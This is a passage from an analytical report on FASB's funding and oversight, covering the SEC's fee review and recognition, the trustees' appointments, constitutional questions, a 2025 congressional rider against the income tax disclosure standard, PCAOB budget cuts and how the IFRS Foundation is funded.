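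A lower fee therefore does not mean that FASB has much less to spend. But if reserves are filling the gap, the FAF will eventually have to find other income, cut FASB's work or ask issuers for a larger fee, which the SEC would have to review.

### How an automatic federal spending cut applies to a private fee

Section 109 is meant to keep the fee out of the federal budget. The fee does not count as "public monies of the United States", and neither FASB nor the PCAOB needs Congress to authorise or appropriate the money each year. By contrast, the fines that the PCAOB collects from auditors fund accounting scholarships, and the PCAOB could originally spend them only if Congress had first provided for it in an appropriations Act.

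Even so, a federal spending cut called sequestration applies to FASB's fee. It takes an automatic percentage off many kinds of federal spending. Congress created it in 1985 to reduce the deficit and revived it in the Budget Control Act of 2011. The White House's Office of Management and Budget determined that the cut covers FASB's spending of the 2025 fee. The SEC accepted this in its order and expected the FAF to work with SEC staff on how to apply the cut.

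For example, in an order on the PCAOB's 2026 budget, the SEC noted that the board had held back $22.8 million in 2025, which it could spend in 2026. The board then had to hold back 5.7% of its 2026 budget, or $20.6 million. Because it released $2.2 million more than it newly held back, its fee fell by that amount.

Sequestration delays part of the PCAOB's spending by a year but does not take the money away. The first year is the hardest, because the PCAOB has to hold back part of its income and has no money released from the previous year to replace it. After that, the money released each year roughly makes up for the new cut, unless the budget or the sequestration percentage changes sharply.

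If the same 5.7% cut applied to FASB's fee in both years, and FASB could also spend the withheld money a year later, it would have held back about $1.9 million in 2025 and would hold back about $1.7 million in 2026. The money released from 2025 would more than cover the 2026 cut. FASB would lose little over time, but it would always have some money it had collected and could not yet spend.

The cut probably applies because the fee is compulsory. Donations to a private foundation would not normally count as federal spending, but the government forces issuers to pay this fee, which makes it look more like a tax. The legal power that stops companies from withholding money from FASB also gives the federal government some control over when FASB can spend it.

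## Who oversees FASB, and what can each overseer do?

The SEC has several powers over FASB, including its review of the fee. The strongest is recognition, because public companies have to follow FASB's standards only while the SEC accepts them. The table compares the SEC's powers with those of the FAF's trustees.

| Decision | FAF trustees | SEC |
|---|---|---|
| Who serves on FASB or as a trustee | Make the appointment | Gives its views before the trustees decide |
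| FASB's budget | Approve it | Looks at it when reviewing the fee |
| Which problems FASB works on | Check that FASB follows its procedures | Refers urgent problems to FASB |
| What a standard contains | No power | Can decline to accept a standard or write its own rule |
| Whether standards have legal force | No power | Grants recognition and can withdraw it |

Congress can also intervene, since it can amend the Act behind the SEC's powers.

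### How the SEC recognised FASB

The SEC relied on private standard setters for more than 60 years before Congress set conditions for doing so. Section 108 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act now lets the SEC treat a private body's standards as "generally accepted" if the body meets five criteria. "Generally accepted" is the legal term for the accounting rules that public companies must follow. FASB and the FAF wrote to the SEC in August 2002 that they met the criteria, and the SEC agreed in its April 2003 policy statement.

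1. The body must be private. FASB qualifies as part of the FAF.
2. It must have trustees who serve in the public interest, and most of them must have had no tie to an audit firm for at least two years. The FAF told the SEC that a majority of its trustees qualified. The SEC concluded from its "past relationship with the FAF" that the foundation served the public interest.
3. It must get its funding through Section 109. FASB did not yet do so, because the fee had not started.
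4. It must have procedures for promptly considering changes to its standards, by majority vote of its members. The SEC found that FASB's procedures qualified.
5. When it adopts a standard, it must consider the need to keep up with changes in business and how far to converge with international standards. The SEC said it expected FASB to look at the international standards on each issue it worked on.

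The SEC also had to decide whether FASB could improve the accuracy of financial reporting and the protection of investors, and concluded that it could.

The funding criterion was circular. FASB needed the fee to qualify for recognition, but it needed recognition before it could work with the PCAOB to collect the fee. The SEC recognised FASB anyway, expecting the money to follow soon. Any new standard setter under a similar law would have the same problem, and would need other funding until it received the fee.

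FASB is a private board, but the SEC's recognition makes its standards legally binding. Companies must follow them in the accounts they file "unless the Commission directs otherwise". Under SEC regulations, accounts that depart from generally accepted principles are presumed misleading, whatever the company discloses in the notes. The SEC does not vote on each new standard before it takes effect.

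Huber argues that the SEC exceeded its authority in 2003 because FASB fails the fifth criterion. He points out that the charter of the FAF, FASB's parent, commits it to educating the public and improving accounting standards but does not mention protecting investors or the public interest. He reads too much into this criterion, which concerns what a board considers when it adopts a standard. As he notes, the board need only consider whether international convergence would serve the public and investors, and FASB can do that whatever its parent's charter says.

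His argument about the evidence is stronger. He says that the 2002 letter simply asserted that FASB met the criteria, and that the SEC accepted without checking what the FAF said about its trustees' ties to audit firms. The SEC had worked with FASB for 30 years and knew a lot that was not in the letter, but an outsider cannot check most of the SEC's findings from the policy statement alone.

### What the SEC expected in return

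In recognizing FASB, the SEC said it expected the board to finish projects on time and weigh costs against benefits. It also expected the FAF to tell it in advance about any planned appointment to FASB or the trustees and to consider its views, though the FAF would still make the final choice. As a precedent, the SEC pointed to 1996, when the FAF consulted it on new trustees at the end of the dispute with Levitt.

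If FASB decides not to take up a problem that the SEC's staff has referred to it, or cannot solve the problem in time, it should tell the SEC promptly. It should also suggest a solution and work with the staff to protect investors from misleading accounts. FASB should make its staff available to explain new standards to the SEC. The SEC also asked FASB to consider relying more on broad principles.

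Referrals give the SEC influence over FASB's agenda even if the SEC never comments on a draft. FASB has limited staff, so an urgent request from the SEC is likely to delay other projects. The SEC wrote that it does not stop FASB from working on other topics and would review requests for a larger budget if a lack of staff slowed FASB down.

The SEC wrote that FASB "must use independent judgment in setting standards" and should be free to explore and discuss any issue. It reasoned that investors and businesses would trust the standards only if they were free from bias.

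### What powers the SEC kept

The SEC can still write accounting rules itself or recognise another body. It also said it would keep monitoring FASB and revise its policy statement if FASB stopped meeting the criteria or expectations, or if it considered a revision "otherwise necessary or appropriate". The last condition lets the SEC reconsider recognition without finding that FASB has done anything wrong.

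The SEC treated its 2003 recognition of FASB as a policy statement, which does not require the public notice and comment that a new regulation usually does. A later SEC could argue that it may withdraw recognition the same way, although companies would probably challenge such a large change in court.

The practical obstacles to withdrawing recognition from FASB are greater. The SEC would inherit thousands of pages of standards, and companies would need to know which rules applied until the SEC had a replacement. Levitt did not face these obstacles in 1996 because the FAF gave way.

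The SEC can make smaller interventions more easily. It can direct companies to depart from a single standard or change when a standard takes effect, as it did with the stock option rule. It can also issue its own guidance on what a standard means. These powers let the SEC correct a bad standard without dismantling FASB, but they also let a company that loses an argument at FASB take it to the SEC.

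### How the trustees choose people and what they cannot decide

FASB is not a separate legal entity, and its members are full-time employees of the FAF. The FAF's trustees could therefore put a lot of pressure on the board if nothing restrained them.

The main restraint on the FAF's trustees is still the charter, which delegates standard-setting to FASB. The FAF reworded that delegation in August 2002, three days before writing to the SEC. The trustees can ask whether FASB consulted properly or why a project is late, but they cannot vote a standard down.

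The FAF has amended its charter several times, so this protection depends partly on the trustees' continued support. If they tried to take back control of standards, they would risk FASB's recognition, because Section 108 calls for the standard setter's own members to decide on changes.

Under the December 2002 bylaws, a full FAF board had 16 trustees: three practising accountants, two financial executives, an investment professional, an accounting teacher, an investment banker, three people with experience in state or local government, and five people from any suitable background. By 2012 the FAF was seeking nominations for the five open seats from investor groups, businesses, academics, consumer groups and regulators, but the sitting trustees still chose who filled them.

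This makes it hard for a company or politician to pack the board, because no outsider controls any of these open seats. But trustees may choose people who think as they do. The main outside check is the SEC's right to give its views, which covers only the candidates the FAF puts forward.

The 2026 search for FASB's next chair shows how the trustees make an appointment. They asked for nominations on 8 January because Richard Jones's term as chair ends on 30 June 2027. The trustees' Appointments Committee oversees recruitment, and the full board of trustees formally makes the appointment (Bond Case Briefs, *Financial Accounting Foundation Board of Trustees Issue Call for Nominations*, 2026). On 18 August the FAF announced that it had chosen Hillary Salo (Bramwell, *Hillary Salo Tapped as Next FASB Chair*, 2026). Her term will run from July 2027 to June 2034.

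Salo has worked for most of the organisations with a stake in the appointment. She started as a technical assistant at FASB, became an audit partner at KPMG and spent time as a fellow in the SEC's accounting office (Ervine, 2026, *Financial Accounting Foundation Names Next Chair of FASB*). She returned to FASB as technical director in 2020 and joined the board as vice chair in July 2024, according to CFO Dive. Jones was a partner at the audit firm Ernst & Young.

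Section 108 restricts audit firm ties among trustees but not among FASB's members. Salo will have spent seven years at FASB before she becomes chair, so she will have had time to distance herself from KPMG. Her seven-year term as chair also protects her from political change, since it will span the presidential elections of 2028 and 2032.

The trustees must also fill the FASB seat opened by Salo's promotion and that of Marsha Hunt, whose second term ends the day Jones leaves. Deloitte's *FAF Appoints New Trustees* (2026) lists four new trustees, who will start five-year terms in January 2027.

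The SEC has ties to the FAF beyond formal consultation. The SEC (2019) publicly welcomed the choice of Jones and noted that the FAF had named Kathleen Casey, a former SEC commissioner, its chair. The current chair, Dalia Blass, used to run the SEC's investment management division. Former SEC officials know what the SEC needs and may be better able to resist its unreasonable requests. But they may also settle disagreements in private, where investors cannot see who gave way.

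### How the SEC has described its oversight since 2025

The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, advises the commissioners on accounting and leads the staff who deal with FASB. On 8 December 2025 he told an AICPA conference that overseeing FASB was one of his office's five priorities. His statement, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC’s Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments*, has no legal force and did not change the 2003 policy.

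Most of Hohl's requests were similar to those made in 2003. He asked FASB to keep its standards up to date, consult investors, companies and auditors earlier, and improve how it weighs the benefits to investors against the costs to companies and auditors.

Hohl's request may favour companies, even though it appears neutral. A company can estimate what it will spend on new software and staff, but investors can rarely put a figure on the value of clearer accounts. FASB could meet the request by gathering better evidence from investors, or it could end up giving more weight to companies because they can supply figures.

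Hohl also wanted FASB and the IASB to narrow the differences between their standards. The two boards had jointly issued a revenue standard in 2014 but had adopted different rules on leases, credit losses, hedging and insurance. Accounting Today's *SEC aims to renew global coordination of accounting, auditing standards* suggested that the SEC might be reviving their joint work. Only three months earlier, Atkins had made his threat over foreign companies' use of the IASB's standards.

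The SEC's influence on FASB's agenda is clearest in cryptocurrency. Hohl praised FASB for taking up crypto projects and for again using the Emerging Issues Task Force, a part-time group, now chaired by Salo, that works on narrow accounting questions. Companies can rely on the group's conclusions once FASB ratifies them. KPMG's *The SEC’s investor-focused agenda* reports that Hohl's staff had been passing along crypto questions from companies.

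In Thomson Reuters' *SEC chief accountant unveils ambitious agenda for audit oversight, standard setting*, Hohl said his office could answer these questions itself because it has the authority to interpret the standards. He said he valued FASB's procedures, and he and Jones were discussing which questions to send to the task force and which the SEC or FASB should answer another way.

It is hard to tell from this whether the SEC is steering FASB. Crypto is a political priority for the current SEC, and FASB's crypto agenda clearly pleases it. But FASB was already working on crypto before Hohl and Atkins took office, and companies needed answers. Referring a question to FASB also leaves it to a board that consults in public, whereas the SEC's staff could have given their own view with much less consultation.

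Hohl also said that his office's staffing had "declined significantly", although he had appointed two deputies and selected nine accounting fellows. A smaller office has less capacity to check FASB's work. It would also struggle to take over standard setting, so the SEC depends more on FASB and can less credibly threaten to replace it.

### Can a private body write binding rules and charge a compulsory fee?

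The Supreme Court limits how far Congress can delegate its lawmaking and taxing powers to private parties. This raises two constitutional questions: whether FASB can write rules that public companies must follow, and whether the FAF's trustees can approve the budget behind a charge that those companies must pay.

The Supreme Court set the basic limit on private regulation in two cases about coal. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), it struck down a law that let the producers of most of the country's coal, together with a majority of miners, set working hours for the rest of the industry. The Court objected to private businesses regulating their competitors. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a revised system in which producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

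FASB looks more like the coal system that survived. Its members give up their other jobs, so they are not regulating competitors, and the SEC can overrule them. But the coal commission decided on the prices, while FASB's standards take effect unless the SEC steps in.

*Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) concerned the audit regulator that Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Congress had declared the PCAOB a private non-profit, but both sides accepted that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes. The SEC appointed the PCAOB's members and could remove them only for good cause. The Supreme Court assumed that the president could also remove SEC commissioners only for cause.

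The Court held by five votes to four that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control. It removed the protection for PCAOB members and let the board continue.

The ruling does not apply directly to FASB's members, because private organisations founded FASB and the FAF's trustees appoint its members. The Court did not rule on the PCAOB's fee. But the case shows that calling a body private in a statute does not settle its constitutional status. If a court treated FASB as part of the government and its members as federal officers, the trustees could no longer appoint them, because the Constitution reserves that power for the president, the courts and the heads of departments. FASB would then lose much of its separation from the SEC.

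*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) is more relevant to the fee. Telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for rural areas, poor households, schools and others. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate each quarter, using projections from the private non-profit company that administers the fund. The advocacy group Consumers' Research argued that Congress had given the FCC too much power, and that the FCC had given too much to the company. The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three.

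The Court held that Congress does not have to set a fixed rate or a maximum for a charge like this if the law gives the agency enough guidance. The phone fund law calls for an amount "sufficient" for the purposes it describes. The ruling helps FASB because Section 109 caps the fee and sets the formula for dividing it.

The part of the ruling about the private company helps FASB less, because the Court relied on the FCC's control over the company. The FCC appoints the directors and approves the budget, and its rules forbid the company to make policy. The company's projections count as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days, so an agency can stay in charge without voting every time. But the company estimates costs, while FASB decides what every public company must report, and the SEC neither appoints FASB's members nor formally approves its budget.

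The Court therefore left open whether the SEC's power to overrule a standard and review the fee gives it enough control over FASB. The power to overrule is probably FASB's best defence, since the SEC could replace any FASB standard with its own rule. A challenger would reply that the SEC has rarely rejected a standard, so its control is mostly formal.

The SEC cannot easily remove the legal doubt about FASB by tightening its control. If it appointed FASB's members, FASB would be more clearly subordinate to the SEC, as the company in the FCC case was to the FCC, but would also look more like the PCAOB and might count as part of the government. To defend FASB in court, the SEC would have to stress its power over the board, but investors trust FASB partly because the SEC uses that power so little.

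More recently, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Court held by six votes to three that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) concludes that the decision lets the president dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will. These probably include the SEC's commissioners, whom the Court had assumed in 2010 to be protected from dismissal at will.

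The ruling may make FASB slightly easier to defend in court, because the SEC, which can overrule it, now answers more directly to an elected president. However, it also exposes FASB to more political pressure. A president still could not dismiss Salo, whom the FAF's trustees appointed, but could replace SEC commissioners who refused to block FASB's fee or withdraw its recognition.

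## Has the fee kept politics out of FASB's budget?

The compulsory fee stopped donors from threatening to withhold money from FASB, but Congress can still interfere with the yearly review that must happen before FASB collects the fee. In July 2025 House Republicans tried to block that review until FASB withdrew an income tax standard. They failed, and the standard took effect. FASB never had to choose between the standard and the money, so nobody knows how long it would have kept the standard without the fee.

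### What the tax standard requires

FASB issued the standard, Accounting Standards Update 2023-09, in December 2023. It makes companies explain their taxes in more detail in the notes to their accounts, but does not change how much tax they owe or how much profit they report.

Companies already publish a rate reconciliation, a table that shows why their tax bill differs from what they would owe at the standard national rate. At the US federal rate of 21%, a company with $1 billion of profit before tax would expect to owe $210 million. If it reports a bill of $150 million, it must explain the $60 million difference in the table. Under the new standard, a public company must sort the differences into eight set categories, such as foreign taxes, tax credits and new tax laws. It must also list separately any item that changes the bill by at least 5% of the expected amount, which is $10.5 million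 for this company.

The standard also requires a company to split the tax it actually pays, after refunds, into federal, state and foreign taxes, and to name each country or state that receives 5% or more of the total. An investor could then see, for example, that a company's low tax bill depends on a tax break that one small country could withdraw.

### Why companies objected

In 2023, while FASB was still working on the standard, 15 Republican members of the House urged it to drop the plan, according to CFO Dive. In their letter, quoted in Accounting Today's *House Republicans propose to withhold funds from FASB*, they said they expected foreign governments to use the figures to audit American multinationals more closely. They also thought foreign competitors, many of which follow international standards, would learn about American companies' tax strategies without having to reveal as much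 about their own.

Trade associations made similar arguments. Crain (2025) wrote *Financial Accounting Standards Board Accounting Standards Update 2023-09*, a letter to the SEC's chief accountant on behalf of the National Association of Manufacturers. He warned that foreign governments in trade disputes with the United States could use the figures to retaliate against American companies. He also thought few shareholders knew enough tax law to understand the figures.

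The best technical objection concerns materiality, the principle that a company need only report what would matter to a reasonable investor. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Accounting Standards Update 2023-09, Income Taxes (Topic 740)* (2025), a letter to SEC chair Paul Atkins, points out that FASB's own conceptual framework leaves this judgement to each company. A fixed 5% threshold removes that judgement. But the threshold also makes companies easier to compare and stops them from treating an embarrassing tax arrangement as immaterial.

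The evidence on cost is weaker. Both associations cite a 2023 survey of 152 companies by the consultancy Phylleos and the National Foreign Trade Council, a business group. Crain mentions only its most striking result, that costs in the affected departments could rise by as much as 62%. The Chamber also gives the average, about 9.9%. The companies made these forecasts themselves before FASB had issued the final standard, and those that disliked the proposal had a reason to guess high. Neil Bass, an accountant who advises companies on tax, told CFO Dive that the first year would take "a decent amount of work", but that companies already had much of the information.

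### How the rider would have worked

On 20 July 2025 the House Appropriations Committee released a spending bill for the SEC and other agencies. Section 529, a type of clause called an appropriations rider, barred the SEC from using its funds to "review or approve the budget" of FASB until FASB withdrew the tax standard.

The rider left the fee in the law, so FASB would still have been entitled to it and issuers would still have owed it. But FASB normally waits for the SEC to find that the fee is consistent with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the SEC's staff could not have done that work without spending the SEC's money.

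Congress has this leverage even though neither body costs taxpayers anything. The SEC covers its whole budget with fees from the financial industry, but Congress still decides each year how much of that money the SEC may spend and on what.

The wording did not quite match the law, since the SEC reviews FASB's fee and does not approve its budget. But the SEC could hardly have reviewed the fee without looking at the budget, which caps it.

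*The Future of Cyber Disclosure Enforcement* (Dunshee, 2025) lists Section 529 alongside four other riders aimed at the SEC. The other four restricted the SEC's own rules and programmes, such as its rule that companies must report serious cyber attacks. Only Section 529 blocked SEC work in order to make a private body change its mind.

The House Appropriations Committee's *House Report 119-236*, published in September 2025, gives the reasons for the rider. The committee thought that the standard departed from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and harmed investors, and that FASB had not done an "independent and thorough cost-benefit analysis". It also directed FASB to withdraw the standard and start again. Directions in committee reports are not legally binding, and FASB is not a federal agency, so the rider gave the committee's demand its weight.

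### Was this a proper use of Congress's power?

Congress created the fee and gave the SEC the power to make FASB's standards binding, so lawmakers have a legitimate interest in how FASB uses both. If they think FASB has failed to study costs properly, they should be able to say so and act. The SEC itself expects FASB to weigh costs against benefits.

The rider was still a poor way to oppose the tax standard. Congress could have passed a law overriding the standard, which its members would have had to defend in public. Instead, the committee put the rider in a large spending bill that the government needed to keep operating. The rider also threatened FASB's other projects, because the fee pays for all of them. Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter on House FY26 FSGG appropriations* (2025), from a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complained that the rider held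 FASB's funding "hostage".

Lynn Turner, a former SEC chief accountant, told Accounting Today that Congress was meddling in a subject it had no expertise in. Paul Miller, an emeritus professor of accounting at the University of Colorado, compared the rider to the Soviet practice of "telephone justice", in which a judge left the courtroom to receive the verdict by phone. Jack Castonguay of Hofstra University told CFO Dive that the threat was "unprecedented", although he compared it with the fight over stock options in the early 2000s. Pfeiffer, an accounting expert, was more worried about the precedent, and told Thomson Reuters that investors would come to see the standards as a mix of FASB's principles and the preferences of whichever government was in power.

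Both sides claimed to be keeping tax policy out of accounting. *Congress Holds the Power to Tax, Not to Decide Accounting Rules* (2025), a Bloomberg Government commentary, defends the long-standing separation between the rules for calculating tax and the rules for reporting to investors. The Chamber used the same principle against FASB, arguing that activists had used accounting standards to shame companies into paying more tax, and that accounts should "reflect, not drive" tax policy.

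### What FASB could have done

If the rider had become law, FASB would have had several options, none of them good.

FASB could have withdrawn the standard. Its members would have had to vote, and its usual procedures call for public consultation first, so the fee might have been delayed for months even if they had agreed at once. FASB could then have issued a similar standard under a new number, because the rider named only Update 2023-09, but Congress could have written another rider.

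FASB could have billed companies without the SEC's review. The Act makes the fee "subject to review", and a lawyer might argue that the review could come later, though nobody has tested this argument. But the PCAOB sends out the bills, and because the SEC oversees it, it would probably have refused to send them.

It could have looked for donations, but that would have put at risk its recognition by the SEC, and so the legal force of every FASB standard.

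FASB would most likely have kept the standard and lived on other money for as long as it could. The fee provides $29.2 million of FASB's $55.3 million budget for 2026, or about $2.4 million a month. Each $10 million from the FAF's reserves would have replaced the fee for about four months, and a draw as large as the $19.0 million the FAF took in 2015 would have lasted about eight. But the FAF may already have been counting on its reserves for part of the other $26 million, which would have left less to replace the fee. Without reserves, FASB would have had to cut its spending roughly in half.

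The rider could have lasted longer than that. Spending laws cover one fiscal year, and the 2026 fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026. When Congress has not agreed on the next year's spending by then, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps the previous year's funding and conditions in place. According to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), the government was running on a stopgap in late November 2026 that was due to expire on 11 December. The White House was by then preparing for another, to last until 31 March 2027 (Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026)). FASB might therefore have gone without the fee for all of 2026 and part of 2027. Without knowing how long the wait would be, it would have found it hard to decide how many staff to keep.

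### How the threat ended

The House committee approved the bill in September, but Congress missed its deadline at the end of that month and much of the government shut down. The law that ended the shutdown, which President Trump signed on 12 November, did not include the FASB clause.

The November law was only a stopgap that ran until 30 January 2026, so the clause could still have returned in the full-year law. Trump signed that law on 3 February, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Services and General Government (FSGG) FY2026 Appropriations* (2026). Its explanatory statement, which the Senate Appropriations Committee published, gives the SEC directions on three subjects, none of which is FASB: crypto expertise, a database of share trades and the timing of a trading fee.

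The reason the clause disappeared is unclear. Both parties and both chambers negotiated the full-year law, so a demand made only by House Republicans was an obvious one to trade away. The need for Democratic votes in the Senate may have protected FASB more than the design of the fee did.

FASB said little in public. In November its chair, Richard Jones, told reporters he could not speculate about whether FASB would withdraw the standard under serious pressure. He stressed that it had been issued and that companies would use it in that year's accounts. Asked whether FASB might bring the standard closer to the international rules, he replied that "our standard setting on that project is done", according to Accounting Today's *FASB updates accounting for purchased loans as it faces funding threat*. An FASB spokesperson told CFO Dive that the board had not recently received a formal request from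 lawmakers to withdraw the standard, although FASB has a process for such requests.

The House could put a similar clause in a later bill, but that is now less likely. Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take over in January, and companies have done most of the work of adapting to the standard. Thomas Georges, of a coalition that campaigns against financial secrecy, predicted in 2025 that interest in the rider would fade once companies had published their first disclosures.

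### Companies turn to the SEC

The trade associations also tried to get the SEC to act. On 3 October 2025, during the shutdown, Crain asked it to direct FASB to withdraw or delay the standard. Alternatively, he suggested, SEC staff could declare that the tax information was not material or that SEC rules did not require it. Companies could then have ignored the standard even if FASB did not withdraw it.

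Crain described FASB as an organisation "whose budget is approved by the Commission". The description overstates the SEC's legal power, but it suggests some companies see the budget as a way for the SEC to influence FASB's standards.

The Chamber then wrote to the SEC on 15 December, asking it to recommend that FASB withdraw the standard, or at least suspend it until FASB had removed the fixed thresholds, before companies filed their first reports under it in early 2026. CFO Dive reported that the SEC and FASB declined to comment. The standard applied to companies' 2025 annual reports as planned, and in March the SEC cleared FASB's fee for 2026.

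These requests were a more legitimate form of pressure than the rider because the associations asked the SEC to judge the standard, not to hold up FASB's money. The SEC has the power to set aside a standard, but it would have had to do so openly and take responsibility for the result.

### Has the fee changed FASB's decisions?

The stock option rule is weak evidence that the fee made FASB bolder. FASB backed down in 1995 and got its way in 2004, after the fee had begun, but by then Enron had collapsed and hundreds of companies were already deducting the cost of options voluntarily. The 1995 retreat was also a response to the Senate, not to a donor's threat.

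The tax standard also fits the idea that the fee helped. FASB completed it in 2023 over the objections of large companies that could no longer punish it by giving less. But FASB had issued standards that companies disliked before 2002, so this example does not prove much.

A better test would compare the drafts and final versions of many standards from before and after 2002. If donors had influenced FASB, its final standards should have moved toward what the largest donors wanted more often before 2002 than after. Even a clear difference would be difficult to interpret, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also brought in new penalties for executives and inspections of audit firms, which may have made companies and auditors more cautious about opposing FASB.

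### What happened to the PCAOB

The PCAOB relies on the same kind of compulsory fee as FASB, but the SEC has much more control over the PCAOB's money, as the 2026 budgets show.

| | FASB | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|
| SEC's power over the budget | Looks at it when reviewing the fee | Must approve it |
| Budget for 2026 | $55.3 million, down about 2% | $362.1 million, down 9.4% |
| Fee for 2026 | $29.2 million, down 11% | $306.0 million, down 18.4% |
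| Pay | Average rise of 3% | Chair's pay down 52%, other board members' pay down 42% |

Issuers pay $280.3 million of the PCAOB's fee, according to the SEC (2026), and brokers and dealers pay the rest. The issuers' share is almost ten times what they pay for FASB, so companies and the SEC have more reason to look closely at the PCAOB's spending than at FASB's.

Congress had already considered abolishing the PCAOB. Early versions of the large tax and spending bill of 2025 would have moved its functions to the SEC, but Congress dropped those provisions before passing the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Private Sector*. An attempt in Congress to block FASB's fee also failed that year. The PCAOB still lost funding, because the SEC could shape its budget without a new law.

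The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes how the SEC reviewed the PCAOB's budget. The PCAOB outlined its plans in March 2025, and the SEC replied with general guidance on the budget. The PCAOB then submitted a preliminary budget, which the SEC's staff examined, meeting the PCAOB's staff several times. On 26 November the SEC responded with a "passback" letter. The PCAOB adopted its budget just over three weeks later, and the SEC approved it on 22 January 2026.

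The order does not include the letter's requests, so it is unclear which cuts the PCAOB proposed itself. The pay cuts very probably reflect the SEC's wishes. In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, Atkins (2026) recalled voting against the PCAOB's budget as a commissioner in 2007 because he thought its members' salaries were too high. He also thanked the current members for their "responsiveness to the Commission's feedback".

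Atkins argued that the fee "functions as a tax" on public companies and brokers, so the SEC must make sure that the PCAOB spends it responsibly. He is right that a compulsory fee needs an outside check on staff pay and the size of the budget, because issuers cannot stop paying if they think their money is being wasted.

But Atkins wanted to check for more than waste. He called the SEC's oversight "a crucial check on the considerable authority" that the PCAOB has over audit firms, and described the budget as a significant part of that oversight. He also wanted a new strategic plan that would take the PCAOB "back to basics" and reduce complex regulation. Using budget review to influence policy may be reasonable for the PCAOB, which inspects and punishes audit firms on the government's behalf. It would be more dangerous for FASB, because the SEC could demand that FASB withdraw a standard in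 return for clearing the fee, the same bargain that Section 529 would have imposed.

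## How is the IFRS Foundation funded without the power to charge companies?

The IFRS Foundation is funded by voluntary contributions and by what it earns from its standards, because nobody can make companies all over the world pay it. Congress could impose FASB's fee because it makes the law for companies that sell securities in the United States. The Foundation is a private non-profit corporation, registered in Delaware and run mainly from London. To give it a similar fee, more than 140 jurisdictions would each have to pass a law or sign a treaty requiring their companies to pay a private body that, in most cases, is based abroad.

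A country can also adopt the standards without paying for them. *IFRS Foundation update* (Madelain, 2025), a set of slides by the Foundation's managing director, listed "Standards as a free good" among the Foundation's weaknesses. In 2025 the Foundation received money from 30 countries and territories and from the European Union. Even counting every EU member as a payer, well over half of the jurisdictions that use the accounting standards gave nothing.

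### Where the money came from in 2025

The IFRS Foundation's income in 2025 was £66.1 million. The figures in the table come from the accounts in its annual report, which separates the two boards because contributors choose which one to fund.

| Source | IASB | ISSB | Total | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictions (governments, regulators and national schemes) | £13.5 million | £14.3 million | £27.8 million | 42% |
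| Licensing, publications and other sales | £12.2 million | £14.4 million | £26.5 million | 40% |
| Philanthropic foundations | under £0.1 million | £6.6 million | £6.6 million | 10% |
| Companies, audit firms and others | £2.6 million | £2.5 million | £5.1 million | 8% |
| Total | £28.3 million | £37.8 million | £66.1 million | 100% |

Licensing brought in £20.3 million, nearly a third of all income. The Foundation owns the text of its standards and charges businesses that want to use it commercially, for example in accounting software. Some licensees pay a fixed fee and others pay more as their sales rise. A licensee needs what it is buying, so it is less likely than a donor to stop paying because it dislikes a new standard.

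The ISSB's money from jurisdictions includes £8.1 million of seed funding promised by supporters in the places that host its offices. The Foundation's agreements with parties in Canada, China, Germany and Japan tie this money to offices and staff there. The agreements helped the ISSB start quickly, but the seed funding was due to run out at the end of 2026.

Most of the philanthropic money comes from charitable foundations, several of which focus on climate. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation and the IKEA Foundation each gave at least £1 million. Many of these grants pay for specific projects, and the IFRS Foundation can count the money as income only when it meets agreed conditions. A donor that sets such conditions has more say over how a standard setter spends its time than one that gives money unconditionally, even if it has no say over what a standard contains.

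The next table groups the largest contributions by where they came from. A country's total covers everyone there who gave, public or private.

| Payer | Contribution in 2025 | Share of contributions | Share of all income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | £4.9 million | 12.4% | 7.4% |
| United Kingdom | £4.8 million | 12.1% | 7.2% |
| Germany | £4.5 million | 11.5% | 6.9% |
| China | £4.1 million | 10.3% | 6.2% |
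| United States | £3.7 million | 9.5% | 5.7% |
| International audit networks | £3.4 million | 8.7% | 5.2% |
| Japan | £3.2 million | 8.1% | 4.9% |
| European Union | £2.6 million | 6.6% | 3.9% |

The six countries in the table supplied 64% of all contributions and 38% of income. The largest payer was Japan's Financial Accounting Standards Foundation, which gave all of Japan's £3.2 million. FASB's largest payer probably covers a smaller share of its budget, about 2.6% in the earlier example, but neither body depends heavily on any one payer. The greater difference is that every contributor in this table could stop paying.

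### How national schemes collect the money

Many companies contribute through a national body that collects the money and passes it on. Germany's national standard setter, the Accounting Standards Committee of Germany, runs a voluntary levy for companies. About 70 companies and business associations paid in 2025, from Deutsche Bank, which gave at least £100,000, to dozens that gave less than £25,000. Germany's institute of auditors collects from audit firms in a similar way. The Foundation publishes each payer's name and a range for the amount. The state of Hesse, home to the ISSB's Frankfurt office, also gives at least £1 million.

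A German company that dislikes a standard can stop paying the levy, but losing one of 70 payers would barely affect the Foundation. An organised protest would be more serious, and the companies could coordinate one through the associations they share.

China's Ministry of Finance created the Chinese scheme and pays at least £1 million into it. The accountants' institute and the stock exchanges in Shanghai and Shenzhen gave at least £500,000 each in 2025. Another 19 organisations, mostly banks, oil companies and telecoms groups, gave smaller amounts. The state owns many of these organisations, and a single government decision could probably stop most of the money despite the number of contributors.

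In France, the economy ministry collects a voluntary levy from companies and audit firms, and the Foundation thanks them as a group without naming them. This may protect the IASB, because its members and staff cannot favour a donor they cannot identify, but it also prevents investors from checking who paid. Germany's published list lets investors check, but it also lets IASB members and staff identify donors.

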